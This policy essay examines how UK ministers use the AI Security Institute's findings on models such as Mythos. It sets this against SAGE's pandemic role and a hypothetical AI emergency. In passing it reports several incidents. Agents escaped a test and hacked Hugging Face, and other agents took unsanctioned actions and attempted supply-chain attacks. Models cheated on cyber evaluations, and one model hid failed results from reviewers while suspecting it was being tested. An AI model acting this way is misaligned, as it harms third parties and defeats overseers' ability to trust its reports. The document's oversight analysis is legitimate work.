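These figures could understate or overstate what Mythos can do. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos was still improving as it approached the limit, so an attacker with more money might get better results. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access to them, but could not say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

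AISI gives its results to the company, with suggestions for reducing the risks, and to the rest of government, then decides what to tell the public. It published its summary of the Mythos tests within about three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, much faster than the government released SAGE's early minutes.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published a separate account of its results for Mythos, which was unusual. By the end of April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models but had devoted only a handful of blog posts to named models. It released many other results in combined form, so outsiders could follow the general trend but did not know what AISI had told ministers about most of the models.

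AISI publishes some things that embarrass it. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it followed this with an investigation into why a later model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack on a target through software it depends on).

### How AISI differs from SAGE

| | SAGE during the pandemic | AISI in late 2026 |
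| --- | --- | --- |
| Who does the work | Outside scientists and officials, assembled for the emergency | Permanent staff, including more than 100 technical experts |
| Place in government | A temporary committee, with a secretariat in the Government Office for Science | Part of the Cabinet Office |
| Who holds the evidence | Hospitals, public agencies and universities | AI companies, which choose whether to give access to their models |
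| Main grounds for secrecy | Ministers were still considering policy, and advisers needed protection | Companies' trade secrets, and details that could help attackers |

Permanent staff give the AI Security Institute (AISI) an advantage over SAGE. AISI has measured models' cyber skills since 2023, so it could quickly compare Mythos with earlier models, whereas SAGE's modellers began in January 2020 with a new virus and hardly any tests. AISI also reported a budget of £66 million a year before its move to the Cabinet Office, while SAGE relied on academics who usually worked for nothing.

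AISI is less independent of government than SAGE. University scientists on SAGE could criticise ministers without risking their salaries, but AISI's staff work for the government they advise. AISI does have an outside advisory board, whose members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Some people work in both scientific advice and policy. Jade Leung was AISI's Chief Technology Officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser at the same time. In September 2026 she became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Vallance also had two roles, chairing SAGE and briefing the Prime Minister on its conclusions. But the AI Taskforce does more than give scientific advice. It drives the government's AI strategy, including its plans for economic growth, so Leung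 helps produce evidence about risk while also working in a team that wants the technology to succeed.

AISI also recruits from the companies whose models it tests. Leung used to lead a team at OpenAI, and other senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If it refused to hire such people, it would struggle to find anyone who understood the models, just as Vallance would have struggled to find vaccine experts with no links to drug companies.

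People also move from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a job at Anthropic and intended to go on chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described the job as a global lobbying role and called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's inquiry correspondence, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

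A bigger difference from the pandemic is that companies control the evidence. Officials could count hospital admissions without a company's permission, but Anthropic could stop almost anyone from testing Mythos. Because testing is voluntary, an institute that embarrassed a developer might lose access to that developer's next model. This risk has not stopped AISI from publishing unfavourable findings. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

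AISI has a better reason for secrecy than SAGE had, because publishing its findings could help attackers. Protecting companies' trade secrets justifies less secrecy, since AISI can tell the public that a model completed an attack without revealing how the company built it.

### What counts as dangerous

AISI's tests produce scores, but someone has to decide what score counts as dangerous. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The table applies four invented rules to this version and the earlier one.

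| Invented rule: the model is dangerous if it | April version | May version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| finishes The Last Ones at least once | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| finishes The Last Ones in more than half of its attempts | Not dangerous | Dangerous |
| finishes both simulations at least once | Not dangerous | Dangerous |
| defeats a network with active defenders | Unknown | Unknown |

All four rules are reasonable, but they lead to different conclusions about the same model. Someone using the strictest rule would have raised the alarm in April, while someone who required evidence from a defended network would still have been waiting for it in May.

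Even the scores are uncertain. If each attempt is independent, a model that succeeds in three attempts out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and one that succeeds in six could have a rate from about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap a lot, so some of the improvement on The Last Ones between April and May could have been luck. The scores also depend on how much computing AISI pays for, and in July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Anyone setting a threshold therefore has to specify how many attempts the model gets, how much computing it can use and what counts as a fair success.

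Better testing could settle some of this, but not how much harm is acceptable. Even if researchers knew how many attacks a model would enable and how many weaknesses it would help programmers fix, whether to release it would still depend on how people valued those outcomes. This is Rudner's problem again, except that the value judgement can be harder to notice in an AI threshold because it is expressed as a number that looks like a measurement.

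*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper critical of military AI, makes the political version of this argument. It notes that governments have not agreed on how much risk from AI is tolerable, and argues that AI companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap with their own answers. It argues that the public should deliberate about acceptable levels of harm to human life. The paper is hostile to the people it describes, but its point about who sets the threshold does not depend on their motives. If ministers let AISI choose the threshold, they would be deferring to it on a political question, however good its scientists are.

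AISI avoided the problem with Mythos by describing what the model could do without declaring it too dangerous to release. In Birch's terms this was light advice, and it left ministers to decide how to respond.

### The American institute

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, is the American counterpart of AISI. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. The two bodies jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in 2024. In July 2026 they reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models on cyber skills.

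American policy on testing is changing quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) calls EO 14409, an executive order on frontier AI, a "significant shift" in the federal government's approach. One of the federation's fellows is working on proposals to strengthen the order with independent assessment and published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

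The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques a proposed framework for federal law. The framework would tie evaluations, whistleblower protections and legal liability to "severe risk" without defining the term. CAISI would later develop the missing measurements with the companies it was measuring. If Congress adopted such a framework, politicians would take credit for passing the law before officials and companies had settled much of its meaning.

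In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American Commerce Secretary, said that CAISI's tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The tests could show that the models were less capable or less secure than American ones, but not whether a country should depend on foreign technology, which is a question about trade and security. Lutnick was closer to sheltering behind the tests than to simply reporting their results, although he advocated the policy openly and was hardly trying to avoid blame for it.

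### Kendall's letter to businesses

Politicians can cite an institute's findings to inform people, to reassure them, to justify acting or to justify not acting. British ministers cited the Mythos tests for at least three of these purposes within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement.

On 15 April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the Technology Secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the Security Minister, published *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter to business leaders. They wrote that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had previously assessed. They warned that AI could now do work that had once required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. They asked every business to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain a basic security certificate, Cyber Essentials, and sign up for free warnings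 from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

Most of this was an ordinary use of evidence. The ministers warned businesses about a new threat and recommended precautions much like those AISI recommended in its own account of the tests.

In their letter, ministers left out AISI's caveat that it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. Ministers had also dropped a caveat over BSE, but this omission was less serious because it made businesses more cautious. The advice also fitted AISI's findings, since a company that installs its security updates is less like the networks that Mythos defeated. Including the caveat would still have strengthened the letter, because it was the best reason to think the precautions might work.

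The ministers also cited an AISI figure carelessly. They wrote that, by AISI's assessment, "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. AISI had measured only the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete on their own. It estimated in November 2025 that that length was doubling every eight months and revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, but it was unclear whether they had started a new trend or made a single jump.

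If the length of these tasks doubles every eight months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year. The factor is about 5.9 if the length doubles every 4.7 months, and 8 if it doubles every four months. The ministers may have had a newer estimate from AISI that took Mythos into account. But they gave business leaders no indication that the figure applied to a particular set of cyber tests and not to AI in general.

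A week later, Ofcom, the communications regulator, described the same evaluation differently. Its *Letter to operators of an essential service* called Mythos "incrementally" more capable than earlier models at exploiting weaknesses. Both adverbs are defensible. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, which looks incremental, but it also finished an attack that no model had finished before, which looks substantial. Each letter conveyed only part of AISI's finding.

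In the letter, Kendall and Jarvis also offered the reassurance that AISI gave the government an "independently verified, robust assessment" of what AI could do. AISI was independent of Anthropic but was part of Kendall's own department.

Kendall and Jarvis asked nothing of Anthropic or any other developer in the letter. Making potential victims improve their defences, without also putting a legal duty on the companies that build the models, was a political choice, and AISI's findings were compatible with either policy. The ministers did not present their choice as AISI's recommendation, but they did not explain it either.

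### The written answer of 28 April

On 21 April, a parliamentarian raised that choice in a written question, asking what assessment Kendall had made of requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in her department, answered a week later. The full text is in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a copy of the official record.

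Narayan wrote that the government's general policy was that "the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use", because AI has many applications, and that the government had promised to help regulators improve their capabilities. AISI's role, he wrote, was to build an evidence base to inform government decisions. He said it worked closely with companies, had tested over 30 models and suggested ways to reduce risks, and that its findings led to "tangible changes" before models were released, "reducing the risk from day one".

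None of this answers the question. Regulating AI at the point of use makes sense for a tool that doctors use, which a medical regulator would oversee. But an offensive cyber tool may be used on a criminal's laptop, where no regulator will be present. Narayan's phrase "the vast majority" also allows for exceptions, and the question was about the systems most likely to be exceptions.

The questioner asked about compulsory assessments before development, but the part of Narayan's answer about AISI described voluntary tests before release. A model can cause harm between those two stages. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Onwurah described the incident in a letter to Narayan that September and asked him whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering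 new legal requirements.

The April answer is the closest that British ministers have come to using AISI to avoid a policy question. It pointed to AISI's existence instead of discussing whether the institute needed more power. A reader could easily conclude that AISI's work made compulsory testing unnecessary, although Narayan cited no advice from AISI to that effect.

Narayan's answer still falls short of sheltering behind AISI, because he presented regulation at the point of use as what "the UK believes" and did not say that scientists had dictated it. If the policy failed, nobody could fairly quote his answer to blame AISI. This assessment would change if AISI had privately told ministers that voluntary access was inadequate, because they would then have been citing its work while hiding its advice. The public cannot rule this out, since ministers do not routinely publish the advice they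 receive from AISI.

### Reassurance from ministers and companies

Before Mythos, ministers had used AISI to reassure people. In December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of tests. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, emphasises that safeguards were improving. The time AISI's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

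Whether a 40-fold improvement makes a system safe depends on the starting point. If the first jailbreak took ten minutes, the later one took six hours and 40 minutes, which is less than a working day. The press release acknowledges that AISI could get past the safeguards of every system it had tested, and that the tests took place in controlled conditions and were neither a forecast nor an assessment of real-world risks. These caveats are better than those Johnson's ministers attached to SAGE's advice in spring 2020.

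Narayan's accompanying statement was more reassuring than the findings. He said the report showed how seriously Britain took responsible AI, which meant "making sure protections are robust", but protections are not yet robust if experts can defeat them in an afternoon. His statement was public relations rather than sheltering, because he was not defending any particular decision. The government also noted that AISI did not intend the report to make policy recommendations, so ministers had no advice to follow or reject.

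Companies have used AISI in a similar way. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it announced that AISI had tested the model before release and shared the results with its American counterpart. Anthropic did not include the results, so customers learned that a government body had examined the model but not whether it had found problems. Later that year, the two institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version, which let readers examine the findings.

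AISI does not certify models as safe, so a test by AISI is poor reassurance on its own. Raconteur's *What the UK’s AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* sensibly recommends that businesses improve their own standards for buying AI instead of deferring to AISI.

A finding that a model is dangerous can also help the company that made it. Anthropic said that Mythos was too powerful for general release, which was both a warning and an impressive claim about its product. AISI's tests supported part of that claim. Sceptics who suspected Anthropic of exaggerating had good reason to welcome an outside check, but Anthropic also gained a government's endorsement of its model's capabilities.

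### Decisions without the institute

Ministers have made some of their firmest decisions on technology without citing AISI. Narayan, who joined the Cabinet table after Burnham took office, gave a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October 2026. In the speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he took credit for banning the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and for announcing a social media ban for children under 16. He defended these measures on grounds of people's safety and children's interests, not laboratory tests.

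He was right not to use science to defend the ban on intimate images. A test can show that a model can produce such an image, but nobody needs a test to decide that the practice is wrong. The ban on social media for children raises more empirical questions, such as how much harm the platforms cause, but AISI's expertise is in advanced AI models.

Advanced models are harder for ministers to judge alone. In the same speech Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", which went further than his April answer but did not commit the government to compulsory testing. That afternoon AISI published the technical practices it thought developers most urgently needed, having begun to advise companies on their conduct as well as report on what their models could do.

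### Burnham and the letter of 29 November

Burnham made AISI's most prominent advice so far public on 30 November 2026, when he quoted it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. AISI's directors had written to him the day before. They said they believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

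The directors based the warning partly on signs that AI companies were using AI to build its successors. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports some of their evidence. Anthropic had said that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. The model suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring because it might act differently when it thinks nobody is watching.

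AISI depended on the companies for some of these figures, including Anthropic's 26%. The Prime Minister, Burnham, had also spoken directly to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on AISI's letter, and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI.

Burnham used the letter to justify acting. He called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt during Britain's 2027 presidency. The four principles he proposed were human control of AI, openness about risks, independent verification and AI that serves the public good. AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December 2026.

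This was a much better use of expert advice than "following the science". Burnham read out the directors' uncertainty along with their conclusion. The Prime Minister's Office published the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on the day of the hearing, and it was also available on AISI's website. Anyone could compare the Prime Minister's words with the advice, which nobody outside government could do in March 2020.

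Burnham also said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, and he presented human control as a principle that countries should adopt rather than as an AISI finding.

Burnham went further than his advisers in places. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes him as saying that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". That is firmer than the view of AISI's directors, who were highly uncertain. He also cited a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, with more reports to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. This is evidence that criminals are using AI, not that AI is escaping human control. A listener could easily have confused the two dangers, especially in the week after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

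The directors dated the letter on a Sunday and Burnham faced MPs the next day, which suggests that AISI and Downing Street had coordinated it. A prime minister can properly ask for advice before a hearing, but what he asked matters as much as it did for SAGE. AISI would write a different letter if asked for its greatest concerns than if asked for the strongest case for a treaty.

Publishing the letter also made it harder for Burnham to avoid blame. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, notes that the G20 summit in Manchester is not until November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long to act. If he does little before then, MPs can quote his own advisers' warning back to him.

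## Would governments shelter behind AI safety institutes in a crisis?

The pandemic suggests that they would, if an AI emergency resembles the spring of 2020 in four ways:

- Every option will hurt someone, so ministers expect blame whatever they choose.
- The public can see the experts who advise them.
- Outsiders cannot easily check what those experts advised.
- Ministers gain something by pointing to the experts.

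An AI emergency would very probably involve painful choices, because hospitals and firms organise their work around AI models and switching one off would hurt people the same day. Ministers might also have less evidence than they did in 2020. It was clear in March of that year that a virus was killing people, but investigators could take days to work out whether a model had caused a failure or had only been running at the time.

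AISI's directors are less visible than Whitty and Vallance were, and few people know their names, even after Burnham quoted their letter to MPs in November 2026. This could change within days. Whitty had been Chief Medical Officer for only five months when he began appearing beside Johnson at press conferences.

Outsiders would find some AI advice even harder to check than SAGE's. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. Even if AISI published everything it knew about such a risk, other experts might be unable to tell whether its judgement was sound. AISI's cyber tests are easier to check, because a model either completes a simulated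 attack or does not.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that ministers would gain by citing experts. The blame experiments suggest that most people shift little blame to those who carry out a politician's work, and AISI is badly placed to take even that. It is part of the Cabinet Office, so voters who think it blundered may blame the Prime Minister. They could also blame a company, which they could not do in the pandemic. But ministers may try the tactic without knowing whether it works, and they may need protection from blame for only a few months.

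The COVID-19 precedent suggests that ministers would be tempted to present AISI's findings as the reason for an unpopular decision, especially while the findings were secret, but that doing so would probably give them little protection.

### Who would advise ministers

Under the UK Government's SAGE guidance, an existing group can become SAGE only if it can advise on every issue involved. AISI would usually fail this test because its staff know how models behave but not, for example, how many operations a hospital can perform without its booking software. AISI would more likely become a sub-group, and its conclusions would go through SAGE to the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and then to COBR. The National Cyber Security Centre would probably contribute too. It leads Britain's defence against cyber threats, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office.

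SAGE may be too slow for the first day. The UK Government acknowledges in its guidance that eminent experts are hard to assemble quickly. It has a separate arrangement, Emergency Coordination of Scientific Advice, for providing joint advice on unexplained releases of chemicals, germs or radiation before SAGE meets, but this does not cover software. So in the first hours of an AI emergency, ministers would probably hear the conclusions of AISI and the cyber centre before any outside scientist had challenged them.

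When no department is the obvious leader in a crisis, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister on which one should lead and coordinates the response in the meantime. The technology department would have been a natural choice for an AI emergency, but Burnham broke it up in July 2026. Peers asked an urgent question about what this meant for AI strategy and funding, according to *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026). In an AI emergency, the Cabinet Office could employ the main experts, run the response and, as in the pandemic, influence when the public could read the advice, all at the same time.

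### What ministers could order

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, concluded that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" caused by AI. It wanted a law that would let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models in an emergency. These details come from Nathan Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary published by the law firm Burges Salmon. TIME reported that the think tank made 34 proposals and warned that, without new powers, ministers' attempts to intervene would have no effect.

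Ministers also need to know when to use their emergency powers. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined emergencies in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. They found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment could fail if a system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. Ministers with the power to shut down a model could therefore act too late.

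Companies could help by reporting incidents early. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes requiring them to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate containment and investigate the cause.

In September 2026 British peers asked for emergency powers such as a "kill switch" to shut down dangerous AI systems, Kelly reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (2026). The government refused within days. It argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it was still available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

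That argument is good for a system that could attack Britain from abroad, but weak when the danger comes from British hospitals using the model, because blocking the model in Britain would remove that danger.

The government has instead proposed narrower powers in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. An amendment of August 2026 would let ministers order companies in sectors such as health, energy and transport to stop using a supplier's products on national security grounds. Martin (2026) explains in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that ministers adapted the powers from those used against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and dropped some transparency safeguards. Ministers would have to announce each order and name the company that received it, but not the supplier. They could also forbid that company to discuss the order.

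On 19 October the government tabled another amendment, intended to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. An opinion piece that month, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), says a new clause in the bill gives ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

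With both sets of powers, ministers could investigate a developer and stop important customers from using its model, but they could not simply order the developer to withdraw the model from everyone in Britain.

### Seventy-two hours

Suppose an American company's model, Alder, runs software agents that book appointments for much of the NHS and handle deliveries and payroll for thousands of firms. At 6 a.m. on a Monday, bookings start to vanish at twelve hospitals, and two delivery companies lose track of their vans. All fourteen organisations use the newest version of Alder, but most also installed an update from the same cloud provider over the weekend. By Monday evening, AISI thinks there is a 60% chance that Alder is at fault.

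Ministers have three options. They can leave Alder running, but if it is at fault, hospitals will lose 8,000 appointments a day. They can make staff approve everything the agents do, which would halve that damage, but hospitals would lose 1,000 appointments a day to the extra work, whether or not Alder was at fault. Or they can withdraw Alder, which would end any damage it was doing, but hospitals would lose 3,000 appointments a day while they went back to booking by hand.

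The table gives the expected losses. For example, at 60%, requiring approval costs 1,000 appointments plus 60% of 4,000, which makes 3,400.

| Option | Appointments lost a day if the chance is 60% | If the chance is 35% | Extra cost to firms a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave Alder running | 4,800 | 2,800 | None |
| Make staff approve each action | 3,400 | 2,400 | £40 million |
| Withdraw Alder | 3,000 | 3,000 | £200 million |

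Ministers should withdraw Alder on Monday evening if only appointments matter. Withdrawal saves 400 more appointments a day than requiring approval, but it costs firms another £160 million, or £400,000 for each extra appointment. Requiring approval costs only about £29,000 for each appointment saved, compared with doing nothing. AISI can estimate the chance that Alder is at fault, but ministers have to decide how much an appointment is worth.

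On Wednesday the developer hands over records that point towards the cloud provider, and AISI lowers its estimate to 35%. At that estimate, requiring approval saves the most appointments, and withdrawal is worse than doing nothing.

| Hours | The value judgement | Who should make it | Where a minister could hide it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–6 | How strong a suspicion justifies alerting ministers | Ministers, in advance, because AISI has to apply the rule alone at dawn | In the absence of a rule, which lets them say that AISI warned them too late or too soon |
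| 6–12 | What to ask AISI | Ministers, with AISI's help on the wording | In a loaded question, such as "Can you rule Alder out?" |
| 12–24 | How likely Alder's guilt must be before the government acts | Ministers, after AISI has reported the 60% | In the word "confirmed", as in "AISI has not confirmed a link" |
| 24–48 | How much lost business is worth an appointment saved | Ministers, with advice from the health department and the Treasury | In the phrase "acting on AISI's advice" |
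| 48–72 | Whether to lift the restrictions at 35%, and how much to tell the public | Ministers, with AISI advising on which details could help attackers | In a claim that security prevents them from explaining |

The wording of the minister's question could decide whether Alder is withdrawn. On Monday, AISI can neither rule Alder out nor prove that it is at fault. If the minister asks whether AISI can rule Alder out, the answer is no, which will seem to require withdrawal, but if the minister asks whether AISI has proved that Alder is at fault, the answer is also no, and that will seem to justify waiting.

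Ministers could shelter behind AISI most easily by doing nothing. During the pandemic, ministers became known for citing scientists to justify restrictions, but on 12 March 2020 Johnson also cited them to justify keeping schools open. If a link were 60% likely, a minister who said "AISI has not confirmed a link" would appear to respect the evidence while choosing, without admitting it, to risk 8,000 appointments a day rather than impose a certain cost on firms.

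The limits on ministers' powers give them another way to shelter behind AISI. Under the August amendment they could presumably order hospitals and delivery companies to stop using Alder, provided that an accident counts as a matter of national security, but many of the firms that use it for payroll would be outside the listed sectors. Ministers would need the developer's consent for a full withdrawal, and the two might announce that the company had "agreed to pause the service following AISI's findings". Both the minister and the company could then claim to have left the matter to the experts.

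A minister might also defer to AISI without sheltering behind it, by doing whatever it seems to prefer and taking full responsibility in public. Outsiders would need to see AISI's advice from both Monday and Wednesday to tell whether a minister was sheltering. A minister who cited the 60% to justify acting but did not mention the 35% would be doing what Johnson's government appears to have done with SAGE's advice in 2020.

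### Four other ways to avoid blame

Blaming the company would be the simplest response, and often the fairest. Unlike a virus, Alder has an owner, whose chief executive MPs can summon. This would work less well if the government had encouraged hospitals to buy Alder, because people might then blame ministers. The company could also reply that AISI had tested the model before its release and suggested improvements. AISI does not certify models as safe, but that may be hard to explain while hospitals are cancelling operations.

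Politicians can also dismiss the experts. In September 2026, Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. A leader who says this has no reason to shelter behind an AI safety institute, because its warnings would only embarrass him. But dismissing experts is easiest before anything has gone wrong. Even under Trump, companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

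An American president who changed his mind during a crisis would have little preparation to rely on. California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on emergency preparedness, points out that "reporting is not response". It says no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

In Britain, keeping the advice classified is a more serious rival explanation. SAGE can already have a secret sub-group, and the August amendment would also let ministers keep a supplier's name secret. But ministers can still shelter behind classified advice. They can say that experts have seen evidence the public cannot see and that it leaves no choice, which is harder to challenge than anything Johnson said about SAGE. British ministers relied on secret intelligence in this way before the Iraq War.

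Finally, ministers might say that they have no power to act, which could be largely true for a foreign model. But MPs would remember that the government had turned down a kill switch, and would attribute the lack of power to a choice that ministers had made and defended.

In Britain, ministers would most likely blame the developer and keep much of the evidence secret, citing AISI mainly to explain why they had not acted sooner. If they published advice they had rejected and gave their reasons, that would suggest the prediction that they would shelter behind AISI was wrong. Burnham's handling of the directors' letter in November is some evidence that a government might be this open, but he agreed with his advisers and did not have to make an unpopular decision within three days.

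### Could there be an Independent AISI?

AI evaluators have far more money than Independent SAGE, which raised about £40,000. METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced models, secured commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, according to its funding update. But evaluators need a developer's permission to examine its models.

Developers have begun to give some evaluators much deeper access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), METR has six people at Anthropic, and the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic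 can require them to redact sensitive information.

These terms are better than the earlier ones. Anthropic could still veto publication when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of one of its risk reports for METR. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* says that Anthropic requested no redactions and that none of the reviewers' conclusions changed. But the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's own report, so the company had already chosen their evidence.

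The first major test of the new terms had mixed results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which readers of a SAGE press statement in March 2020 could not have known.

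Evaluators have less freedom at OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's terms. Its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can say publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

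Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work as essential. One limit is that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce says that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

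Some critics think even the Anthropic arrangement is worth little. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before Anthropic announced the details, argues that METR has too few staff, is socially too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges is right that access by invitation can end at any time. But METR told readers how much Anthropic had redacted, which suggests that it is willing to embarrass the company.

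These evaluators check companies, not governments. In the Alder case, METR's staff would be useful only if they happened to be working inside the company that made Alder, and they would have to clear their findings with the company while ministers were deciding. In July 2026, METR published ideas, summarised on its blog, about how outsiders could investigate a model after an incident and what access they would need. An access agreement signed before the emergency would be far more useful than one negotiated during it.

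A rival committee could still form without inside access. Hospitals and delivery companies would have their own records of what Alder's agents had done, and the committee could use these as Independent SAGE used public data. If the model's weights were public, anyone with enough computing power could test it. Even without access to the model, the committee could question the government's estimate of the harm withdrawal would do and its choice between patients and firms. It would be least useful in judging whether Alder was at fault, which is the question ministers would most want to cite AISI on.

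Such a group would also need expertise and repeatable tests, not just a famous founder. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that both matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If outsiders could not repeat a test, the public would have to judge a disagreement between AISI and a rival by which group it trusted more.

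### Applying the remedies from the pandemic

The pandemic led to five main proposals for making it harder for governments to hide political choices behind scientific advice. All have some use in an AI emergency, but the case for secrecy differs for each.

AISI could promptly publish its conclusion and the date it reached it, even if it held back methods. There are good reasons to hold those back. Details of how a model caused harm could help people repeat it, and a system that had escaped control might be able to read the government's plans online. METR's list of what it could not discuss is a useful model, because it shows readers where the gaps are. Silence is also a security risk. If the government says nothing about the vanished bookings for a week, other people will supply an explanation. The Alan Turing Institute's security researchers have warned that people use AI to spread disinformation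 and incite violence after major incidents (Horton, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, 2026).

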